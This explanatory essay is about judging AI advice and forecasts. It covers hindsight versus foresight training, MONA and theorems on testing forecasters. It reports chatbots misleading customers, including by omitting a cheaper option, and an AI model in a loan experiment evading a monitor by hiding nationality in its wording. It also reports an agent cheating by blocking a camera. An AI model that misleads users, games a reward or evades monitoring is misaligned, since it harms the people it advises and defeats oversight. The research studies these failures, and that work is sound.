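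Participants each saw a list of products with the features hidden and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about that feature or about prices, and the chatbot gave replies that the researchers had generated in advance. They then bought a product or left without one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, only buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

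The researchers also calculated each customer's *true utility*. It was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase didn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 for a television would score 0.77 if the cheapest suitable one was $1,438.

| | Chatbot trained on foresight ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
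|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical because a customer who can't see the specifications has much the same experience whether the chatbot's assurance is true or false. Individual ratings varied by about a point, so with 100 people per chatbot, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.05. These ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

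Customers who gave higher first ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings also tended to get better results. The researchers detected no such relationship for the other chatbot. A customer couldn't know which kind she was consulting, so she couldn't tell whether her first rating was informative.

Participants spent about five minutes on the task and earned $1.10, and the requirements were not their own. A person spending her own money might ask more questions or look up the product elsewhere. That would be harder with advice about an event decades away.

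### Simulating the outcome

Developers can't easily collect hindsight ratings from real life. They would have to wait for the outcomes, and they would have to let people act on bad advice. Liang and colleagues replace the real outcome with a simulated one, in five steps:

1. The chatbot advises a user, who may be a person or another language model playing the part of one.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying a product.
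3. A language model serving as the world model simulates what happens next. The developers leave the conversation out of its prompt.
4. An evaluator looks at the conversation together with the simulated outcome, and picks the better of two such cases.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these choices as they would in ordinary RLHF.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the evaluator and the world model, so the training used no human ratings. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority's choice matched the model's every time. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the experiment with 200 people doesn't depend on this check, because its participants judged the finished chatbots directly.

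Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on how the chatbot describes a product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. They tested this by simulating outcomes with the chatbot's own, weaker model. When trained on ordinary foresight ratings, one version of the chatbot scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training with the larger world model raised true utility to 0.18, and training with the weaker one raised it to 0.12.

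The argument holds for exaggeration that doesn't affect the simulated outcome, but the chatbot also influences which option the user picks, and a simulator may overrate some options. If the simulator overestimates future stock returns, a chatbot will earn good ratings by moving savers into stocks, even if it has to mislead them. An inaccurate simulator therefore removes the incentive to mislead only when its errors don't favour particular options. The shopping experiments are a weak test of this because each product either had the required feature or didn't.

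Simulated outcomes can also leave out the comparison the user needs. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot described the $950 machine as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The evaluator saw only the outcome of that purchase, which met the requirement, and could not tell that the customer could have saved $180. Showing the evaluator the facts about every product would expose the omission, but for most advice nobody has such facts.

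### What a simulation cannot add

When customers gave their first ratings, the chatbot had the full list of the televisions' features, so revealing the outcome meant showing customers information the system already had. This isn't true for a saver choosing a plan for 2060, because neither her adviser nor the simulator has access to future stock prices.

A simulator can only generate futures from the information it already contains. Suppose it gives a town a 30% chance of flooding within twenty years. About 30 in every 100 simulations will include a flood, and the average rating of advice to build a wall will reflect that 30%. If the real chance is 60%, running more simulations won't correct the error. A hindsight rating of a simulated future is therefore, in effect, the simulator's foresight rating. That rating may still be better than a layperson's if the simulator contains more relevant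 knowledge and the adviser's presentation can't influence it.

The length of the simulation matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator looks ahead only *N* periods, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the comparison between two policies can be wrong by at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference. With years as the periods and γ at 0.95, the error could be up to 57% of that difference with ten years of hindsight and up to 17% with 34 years. These figures assume that the evaluator sees what really happens in those years, which a simulation can't guarantee.

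Later work has used simulated consequences in harder settings. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), a proof of concept, projects how a model's advice would affect society and uses the projections as feedback. It reports a substantial improvement in the model's behaviour. But the projections are themselves long-range forecasts, so the feedback is only as reliable as the simulator's representation of society.

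*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) includes a stronger check on a model trained on simulated patient interviews. The model's gains held when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts. In 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, training more than halved the rate at which the model underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. The simulator correctly showed the direction of improvement in every clinical category, but it couldn't estimate the size of the differences between models. The psychiatrists had expertise that the simulator lacked, but they too were judging interviews and couldn't say how real patients would have fared months later.

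Training can also use outcomes without asking anyone to rate them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters on replayed business records. The software restores a business to its state on a particular morning and runs four continuations with the same future random events, so differences in financial return reflect the decisions and not luck. The method works because a program generates the business's future, so it can't show how a saver like Caitlyn Yingling would do with 80% in stocks compared with 40%.

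### Approving each step in advance

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping outcomes out of the ratings altogether. They worry that an AI system trained to act in several steps and rewarded for the final result may learn to use early steps to make the later evaluation easier to pass. They call this *multi-step reward hacking*, and an overseer may not notice it because no single step looks wrong.

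Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what each step can earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system chooses the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, it chooses the action with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer bases her approval of each step on how useful she expects it to be, without seeing its results. The system can still plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can recognise. Training gives it no incentive to set up a trick that would work several steps later.

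In one experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

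With ordinary training, the model evaded the monitor by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the later decision reflected the difference in tone. Under MONA, the rewriting step received no reward for a successful decision, so training did not encourage such hints. The MONA-trained model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without information about nationality.

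The researchers then based the approval on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision for each rewritten application, and they used its score as the approval. With this change, the hidden signals came back. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend, because feedback from a simulated future rewards any trick that also works in the simulation.

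The disagreement is partly about which failure matters more. The television chatbot misled its customer in a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent this. They also prove that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, for example by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well. They would rely on other methods to catch such answers, and they expect one misleading step to be easier to detect than a plan spread over many. That is plausible when the overseer can check the claims in a reply, but much less plausible when the reply is a forecast for 2060, which can't be checked yet.

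MONA depends heavily on the overseer's foresight. She has to judge whether each step makes the plan more likely to succeed, even if she couldn't devise or carry out the whole plan herself. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough to evaluate accurately. This can work for a computer program, which an overseer can inspect piece by piece. But dividing Yingling's retirement plan into monthly contributions would not help an overseer judge whether putting 80% in stocks is wise.

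Imperfect foresight can still be useful. Farquhar and colleagues also trained an agent in a simple grid world, where its task was to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the agent could cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less reliable, but letting it plan somewhat further ahead restored good performance without leading it to cheat. The errors a persuasive adviser causes are harder to cope with than random ones, because they all favour its own recommendations.

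An overseer who lacks foresight could leave the judgement to someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people trade on what they expect to happen. She would then have to make sure they were answering the right question. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden hints about nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would lead her to approve the trick unknowingly.

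Restricting a system to plans whose value the overseer can see can also rule out good plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had little reason to approve it beforehand. Go has an exact definition of winning, so the result could show that the move was good. With surprising financial or medical advice, the overseer may be unable to tell a discovery from a mistake until much later. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

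*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) trained agents in the same grid world using approval from a learned model. The agents fell short of the best performance the task allowed, and the paper leaves open whether longer training would improve them or bring the cheating back. It also describes a dilemma for overseers of scientific research. Approving experiments for producing statistically significant results recreates the pressure that leads to false discoveries, but checking only whether researchers followed a preregistered plan may be too restrictive to allow any discoveries.

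## What a record of past forecasts can prove

An evaluator who can wait for a forecaster's predictions to resolve can compute a Brier score for them. The score reflects luck as well as knowledge, so she needs many resolved forecasts to tell the two apart.

### How many forecasts it takes

Imagine two people answering the same yes-or-no questions. Anna knows the true chance of each event, which is always either 70% or 30%. Ben knows nothing and always says 50%. When the likelier answer turns out to be right, Anna scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.25, so she gains 0.16 on him. When it turns out to be wrong, she scores 0.49 and he again scores 0.25, so she loses 0.24. Her average gain per question is

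0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04,

which is the difference between their expected Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.25.

Her gain on a single question varies much more than that. It is either +0.16 or −0.24, two values 0.40 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.183. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of declaring Anna better when she is only as good as Ben, and wants an 80% chance of detecting her advantage if it is real. The number of independent questions she needs is about

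((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 130.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With only ten questions, Ben would match or beat Anna's score 35% of the time.

Ben is easy to beat because he knows nothing. The table shows how the number grows when Anna's rival makes forecasts that point in the right direction but are too cautious.

| What the rival says when the true chance is 70% or 30% | Anna's average gain per question | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
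|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.04 | 0.183 | about 130 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.092 | about 520 |
| 65% or 35% | 0.0025 | 0.046 | about 2,080 |

Each time the difference between the two forecasters' probabilities halves, the evaluator needs four times as many questions. She also needs a stricter test if she is looking for the best record among many forecasters, because about five in a hundred who are only as good as Ben would pass the current test by luck.

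These numbers apply to independent questions, but ten questions about share prices in the same year largely depend on the same events. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, and Anna's gains on any two questions in a group have a correlation of 0.2. The evaluator then needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or about 360 instead of 130. If Anna's gains on any two questions in the whole set have that correlation, perhaps because all the questions depend on one country's economic growth, even an unlimited number of questions gives the evaluator no more information than 1/0.2 = 5 independent ones.

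Long horizons make this worse. A weather forecaster can produce 130 resolved forecasts in little more than four months, though they won't be fully independent because wet days tend to cluster. Someone who makes ten independent ten-year forecasts a year needs 13 years to make 130, and the last ones resolve ten years later. Telling Anna from the rival who says 60% or 40% would take about 62 years. The forecasters could make all their predictions at once and wait only ten years, but then one financial crisis could affect most of the outcomes. By the time the results are in, a human forecaster may have retired, and an AI developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

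### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

So far Anna and Ben have said what they believe. A forecaster who knows the evaluator's test might instead choose his forecasts to pass it. Economists who study this problem often use the word *charlatan* for a forecaster who claims relevant knowledge but has none.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against Nature. If the charlatan follows a fixed rule, Nature can always defeat him by sending rain when he puts the chance below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra proved that if he picks his forecasts partly at random, and Nature must settle each day's weather before seeing the forecast, he can become calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. He needs to remember past weather and his own past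 forecasts, but he doesn't need to know what causes rain.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that seven years passed between the first report and publication. His own proof is short:

1. Treat forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may announce only 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, so both players have a finite number of strategies.
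2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. Each morning she could work out the chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Rounding would cost her at most five points of accuracy. Over enough days, luck would cost her no more than another five on average.
3. For every strategy of the rainmaker, then, the forecaster has a reply that keeps her calibration error within ten points. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which the players may randomise. It implies that she also has a single randomised strategy that does this well against *every* strategy of the rainmaker.
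4. She can use that strategy without knowing what the rainmaker is doing, and so can a charlatan.

The third step is the surprising one because, in these games, if every lock has a key, then one key opens every lock, which isn't normally true.

Hart also shows that after *N*³ forecasts, the charlatan can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*. The charlatan therefore needs 1,000 forecasts to guarantee an expected error of at most ten percentage points, and 8,000 for five. So if an evaluator sees 1,000 forecasts with an average calibration error of ten points, a charlatan could have achieved the same result.

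The Brier score is a harder test than calibration alone. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) recommend using it to identify expertise because it is the sum of calibration error, which anyone can make small, and a *refinement* score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones. In the umbrella example, both forecasters were calibrated, so the whole gap between their scores of 0.21 and 0.12 comes from refinement.

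A Brier score on its own is still hard to interpret, because it also depends on how predictable the events are. Nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. An evaluator could allow for this by checking whether a forecaster's score is as good as her own probabilities imply, but that test is easy to pass. If she always says 50%, her probabilities imply a score of 0.25, and she will score exactly 0.25 whatever happens.

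### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem isn't limited to calibration. He considered any rule that passes or fails a sequence of forecasts after comparing it with the outcomes. His only condition was that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities must be likely to pass, say at least 95% of the time. For every such rule, a charlatan can produce forecasts that are just about as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

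The proof uses the same kind of game, with the test's verdict in place of the calibration error. Whatever process Nature uses to produce the outcomes, a forecaster who knew it would pass the test 95% of the time. By a version of the minimax theorem, some random way of choosing forecasts must then pass about 95% of the time against every process. If charlatans can pass as often as experts, the evaluator can't use a pass to tell them apart.

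This result covers nearly all the ways people score forecasters. Statisticians call a test *prequential* if it uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. Suppose a hydrologist gives the chance of a flood at the start of each year, and the town doesn't flood in the first three years. A prequential test uses her forecasts for those years and the fourth. It doesn't use what she would have forecast for the fourth year if the town had flooded in the second.

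More data doesn't remove the difficulty. In 2008 Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end date, provided that any failure shows up after a finite number of outcomes. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya 2008) covers tests whose verdict can depend on an infinite sequence of outcomes. Its theorem applies to all prequential rules that meet a mild mathematical condition, which any rule usable in practice would satisfy. A tester could therefore watch a charlatan forever without catching him. She can do better only by asking for more than a forecast for the next period, assuming something about the world, or bringing in a second forecaster.

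### Asking for the whole theory

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory must give the probability of the next outcome after every possible history, including those that never happen.

For each theory, their test specifies in advance which sequences of outcomes would lead to rejection. The theory itself gives these sequences a total probability of zero, so a true theory passes with probability one. The test also chooses them so that a charlatan can no longer guarantee a pass. However he randomises over theories, he is sure to fail on some sequences of outcomes. A modified version rejects theories after a finite number of outcomes, but has a small risk of rejecting a true one.

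Olszewski and Sandroni's test gives only limited protection against charlatans. They don't claim that a charlatan will probably fail it, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. Given any finite list of possible processes, a charlatan can still make himself almost certain to pass if the true process is on the list. They also don't confidently recommend the test, because nobody has studied its other properties in depth.

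It also demands a lot from the forecaster. For twenty yearly questions about whether a river will flood, a complete theory contains 2²⁰ − 1 probabilities, or more than a million. No hydrologist could write them all down, but a computer model that calculates each year's risk from past floods already implies them. An AI developer could likewise deposit a frozen copy of a forecasting system, though a chatbot that searches the live internet would be harder to freeze. The tester could then run the copy on a different history to see what it would have predicted.

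### Assuming something about the world

The impossibility results apply to a tester who must be fair to every possible expert, however strange the process that produces the outcomes. A tester willing to rule out some processes can do better.

Suppose everyone agrees the outcomes are independent tosses of one biased coin, and the expert claims to know the bias. The tester can ask for that number and then toss the coin 400 times. An expert who knows the bias will be within five percentage points of the observed frequency at least 95% of the time, while someone who picks a number at random will be that close at most 10% of the time. The minimax argument fails here because the coin itself could be chosen at random. An expert who knew only the probability of each coin being chosen would not know which one was being tossed, so he could not reliably pass the test either.

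The assumption has to be strong. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) relaxed the coin example slightly by allowing for experts who are unsure of the bias and revise their forecasts after seeing more tosses. With that change, a charlatan can again manipulate every test that uses a fixed number of outcomes. They constructed a test that he cannot manipulate, but it needs an infinite sequence of outcomes.

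In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues restrict experts to theories that can be learned from data, as the standard models in statistics can. The expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester checks that prediction. An expert who knows the process that generates the data passes, and a charlatan can't manipulate the test. A lay evaluator could similarly ask an adviser when he expects to know enough to make a claim she can check. For retirement advice, that date may come too late to help her.

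A tester can also use her own opinion as the benchmark. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a tester who starts with beliefs about how the outcomes might arise, updates them as results come in, and compares the expert's forecasts with her own. If her beliefs are reasonable, she will probably tell an informed expert from an uninformed one. However, she will reject a genuine expert if she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself. That may be acceptable, since such an expert adds little to what she can find out. But a non-expert may not have an opinion precise enough to compare with the expert's forecasts.

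### Comparing rivals

A tester who has two forecasters can ask which one knows more. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, argue that this is usually the better question. A decision-maker who dismisses her only expert must still rely on something else, perhaps her own untested intuition.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, proved that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed. It needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and uses only the forecasts the experts actually make. It also reaches any desired reliability within a fixed, finite time. The test uses the *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what actually happened. Each time the likelier answer is right, the ratio in Anna's favour grows by a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Each time it is wrong, the ratio shrinks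 by a factor of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If seven of ten questions go her way, the ratio is

1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3,

which is weak evidence. If 70 out of 100 do, it is about 3,700. If only 60 out of 100 do, which would be unlucky for her, it falls just below 1 and slightly favours Ben.

Comparing a charlatan with a rival who knows the chances can help expose him. He can choose forecasts that pass a particular test, but he can't make them fit the outcomes as well as hers do unless his numbers end up close to them. In that case the test may fail to tell the two forecasters apart, but the tester loses little by listening to him.

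The main weakness of this comparison is that it assumes one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither is, the likelihood ratio will still favour one of them. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, give an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. A comparison should favour the first, although both are wrong. They also show that no test can always rank a correct forecaster higher, whatever strategy the other one uses.

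Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a test that both forecasters can fail. It checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. On the days when Anna says 70% and Ben says 50%, it can't rain on both 70% and 50% of the days, so at least one of them is wrong. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass, whatever the others do. The test can require a lot of data, because the tester needs enough days of each combination that matters. Two forecasters who each use ten probabilities can produce 100 combinations, and three can produce 1,000.

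Rivals should also make their forecasts without seeing each other's. Foster and Hart describe a simple procedure, *calibeating*, that improves on any forecaster's Brier score by using her forecasts and the past outcomes to correct her calibration errors. If an expert is good at sorting risky years from safe ones but exaggerates the risks, someone who knows nothing about rivers could copy her forecasts, lower the probabilities and get a better score.

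### Contracts that only the informed would accept

Some economists look for evidence in whether a forecaster is willing to be tested. This approach appeals to people who have little time to evaluate a forecaster, because the forecaster accepts or refuses the test before the outcome is known.

Suppose an evaluator offers $1,000 for a forecast, with a penalty of $10,000 if it fails a test that genuine experts fail 5% of the time. An expert gains $500 on average. If the test is manipulable, a charlatan can expect about the same, so he accepts too. If it isn't, he could lose $9,000, and he can't rule that out by randomising his forecast. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a charlatan who judges the offer by its worst case will refuse it, though a more hopeful one may accept.

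Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose a contract for two rival forecasters. Each receives the amount by which his Brier score beats the other's, or pays the shortfall, and also gets a small bonus. Suppose a full point of Brier score is worth $1,000, the bonus is $20, and the true chance of an event is either 30% or 70%. An informed forecaster can always expect at least the bonus, because nobody can expect a better score than someone who announces the true chance. An uninformed forecaster with an informed rival does best to say 50%. This is 0.2 away from the true chance, so he expects to score worse by 0.2² = 0.04, which costs him $40. After the bonus he expects to lose $20, so he refuses the contract.

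This works even with a single outcome. But it relies on the uninformed forecaster to fear that his rival is informed and to decide based on the worst case. Barreras and Riascos note that two uninformed forecasters who give identical answers both collect the bonus.

Theorists usually define an expert as someone who already knows the probabilities. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) instead defines an expert as someone who knows how to find out more. In the paper's contract, the forecaster receives a fixed payment, names the outcome they consider least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome happens.

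In their example, one theory gives an event a 75% chance and another gives it 25%. Suppose the event is the success of a medical treatment. A forecaster who thinks the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, whichever outcome he names. A specialist who starts with the same opinion can run a pilot study that points to the correct theory three times out of four. If she then names the outcome that the study makes less likely, her chance of paying falls to 37.5%.

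Now suppose the payment is $375, the penalty is $800 and the study costs $50. The specialist expects to pay $300 in penalties and $50 for the study, so she would gain $25 on average. The charlatan expects to pay $400 in penalties, so he would lose $25 on average and should refuse. They have the same beliefs when they decide and differ only in their ability to learn.

The contract doesn't deter a charlatan who is convinced that the treatment works. He expects to pay the penalty only 25% of the time, or $200 on average, so he accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all charlatans regardless of their beliefs, and that if experts have no chance to learn, such a contract deters no charlatans at all. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of how much an expert could learn and what it would cost.

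These contracts would be hard to use for advice about 2060. Someone would have to hold the money for 34 years and collect the penalty from an adviser who may have died or gone out of business. A chatbot has no money to lose, so the contract would have to bind its developer.

### How far the theorems apply in practice

The impossibility results are less alarming for an ordinary evaluator than they first appear. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that the general proofs establish that a way to cheat exists, but not how to construct it. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Fortnow and Vohra that would take a great deal of computation to manipulate. Calibration tests are an exception, because theorists have published explicit procedures for passing them.

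A charlatan also has to know which test he faces, because no single strategy passes every test. An evaluator therefore gains something by keeping her test secret until the forecasts are in. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that if she picks a prequential test at random, a charlatan who knows each test's chance of being picked can still make himself likely to pass.

The theorems also answer a narrower question than most evaluators have. *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts* (Olszewski and Pęski, 2011) observes that work on testing experts doesn't specify what the tester gains from learning whether a forecaster is informed. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs forecasts that improve her decisions. If a forecaster has separated wet days from dry ones for years, she has good reason to listen to him, even if no test could certify that he knows the true probabilities.

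AI forecasting systems resemble the theorists' charlatan more than most people do. They can make thousands of forecasts on questions that resolve quickly, and their developers may train them on the same measure that evaluators later use. A system trained only to reduce calibration error could do so without learning much about the events, even if nobody intended this. Training on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes that shortcut, because it also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

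Manipulation is less of a concern for long-range forecasts. At ten forecasts a year, Hart's charlatan would need a century to guarantee a calibration error of no more than ten points. The evaluator's main difficulty is having too few results to tell skill from luck.

### Judging advice by a single outcome

People tend to read too much into a single result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to judge decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor went ahead. The students knew they had all the relevant information the doctor had, yet they rated the decision higher, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the operation succeeded than when the man died.

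On the figures in the story, the decision was good whether the man lived or died. With the operation, he would live to 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8 on average, compared with 65 without it. A doctor who made the same choice for 100 such patients should expect about eight deaths, and none of those deaths would show that she had chosen badly. In their study of monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people also rated a choice more highly if the rejected option would have gone badly. Outcomes affected the ratings even of people who said that they should not. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 692 Americans in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found the bias.

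Paying some attention to the outcome is reasonable for a lay evaluator, who often doesn't know what the adviser knew. Suppose that good advisers' recommendations turn out well 70% of the time and poor advisers' 50% of the time, and that she considers her adviser equally likely to be either. After a bad result, the chance that he is a good one falls from 50% to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

After a good result it rises to about 58%. Either change is too small to justify much praise or blame.

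This limits what a developer can learn from hindsight ratings collected after real outcomes. If Caitlyn Yingling follows the chatbot's advice to hold 80% in stocks and retires just after a crash, she may rate the advice as terrible even if it was the best available. Averaging over thousands of users removes most of the luck if their results are independent, but much less if they all retire just after the same crash.

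## Whether accuracy on short forecasts carries over to long ones

An evaluator who can't wait until 2050 to check a forecast may be able to check the same forecaster's predictions for this year. If those come true, she is likely to conclude that she should believe his predictions for 2050 too. Even when he has made enough forecasts to rule out luck, she is still assuming that whatever helped him with this year's questions will also help with questions about 2050, and that enough of what will decide the later outcome is already visible today.

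A simple model shows how much depends on what is visible today. Suppose a quantity drifts around a long-run average. Each year it keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from that average, and random events supply the rest. A forecaster who knows the average, ρ and today's value can account for

ρ²ʰ

of the variation *h* years ahead, and nobody with today's information can do better. If ρ is 0.99, that is 98% after one year and 61% after 25. If ρ is 0.9, it is still 81% after one year but only about 0.5% after 25. A forecaster could build up an impressive record on one-year questions about either quantity, but he could say something useful about 2050 only if ρ were 0.99.

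### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected forecasts in the late twentieth century from specialists in world politics. Most looked one to five years ahead. People became less accurate the further ahead they looked, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject. Specialists struggled to forecast more accurately than educated people from other fields.

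Tetlock also asked a few questions that nobody could fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also judged whether various national borders would change.

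The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rule assigns every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed in that period. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is a demanding benchmark.

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
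| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores were worse for longer forecasts, partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. Comparing each group with the base-rate rule roughly corrects for this. The border forecasters' error was about two thirds of the rule's at five and ten years but nearly nine tenths of it at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage. The nuclear specialists' error was a third of the rule's at ten years and half of it at 25. On average, they gave the countries that tested a weapon within 25 years a 72% chance of doing so, and the other countries a 9% chance.

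Long-range forecasting skill therefore exists on at least one subject. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters would have a chance of succeeding, and they don't claim that the result holds more widely. Specialists did no better than other forecasters on questions about borders, and a lay evaluator could not have learned from their credentials which subject to trust them on.

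In the study, accuracy seemed to fall more slowly for forecasters who had done well early on. But the forecasts were cumulative, so the same events could count towards both early and late scores. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 counted as a hit for the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, and anyone who foresaw them scored well on all three. North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, was the only country on either list to do so more than ten years after a forecast, and only for the people who had answered in 1988. One such event is very little evidence about how well anyone foresees change that far ahead.

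Even a forecaster who judges the next few years well can go wrong when he extends the forecast. If the chance of an event is 10% in each five-year period, the chance that it happens within 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Forecasters who gave a probability of 10% or more for the first five years mostly raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stay too close to their first number, though a forecaster may also have good reason to expect the risk to fall.

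A track record is a weaker guide for rare events, because a good record may consist of years in which the event didn't happen. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The specialists on nuclear weapons put it at 5% and the others at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate over ten years wouldn't have helped in choosing between them.

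### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Within a year or so, skilled forecasters seem able to predict further ahead than others. *Superforecasters* are people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

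A larger project aimed to find out whether this skill extends to forecasts about the distant future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

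The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 57th percentile, and this difference could be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

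Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or slow trends that continued. Someone can score well on such questions by expecting little to change, so the scores are poor evidence of who would foresee a catastrophe or an abrupt technological change.

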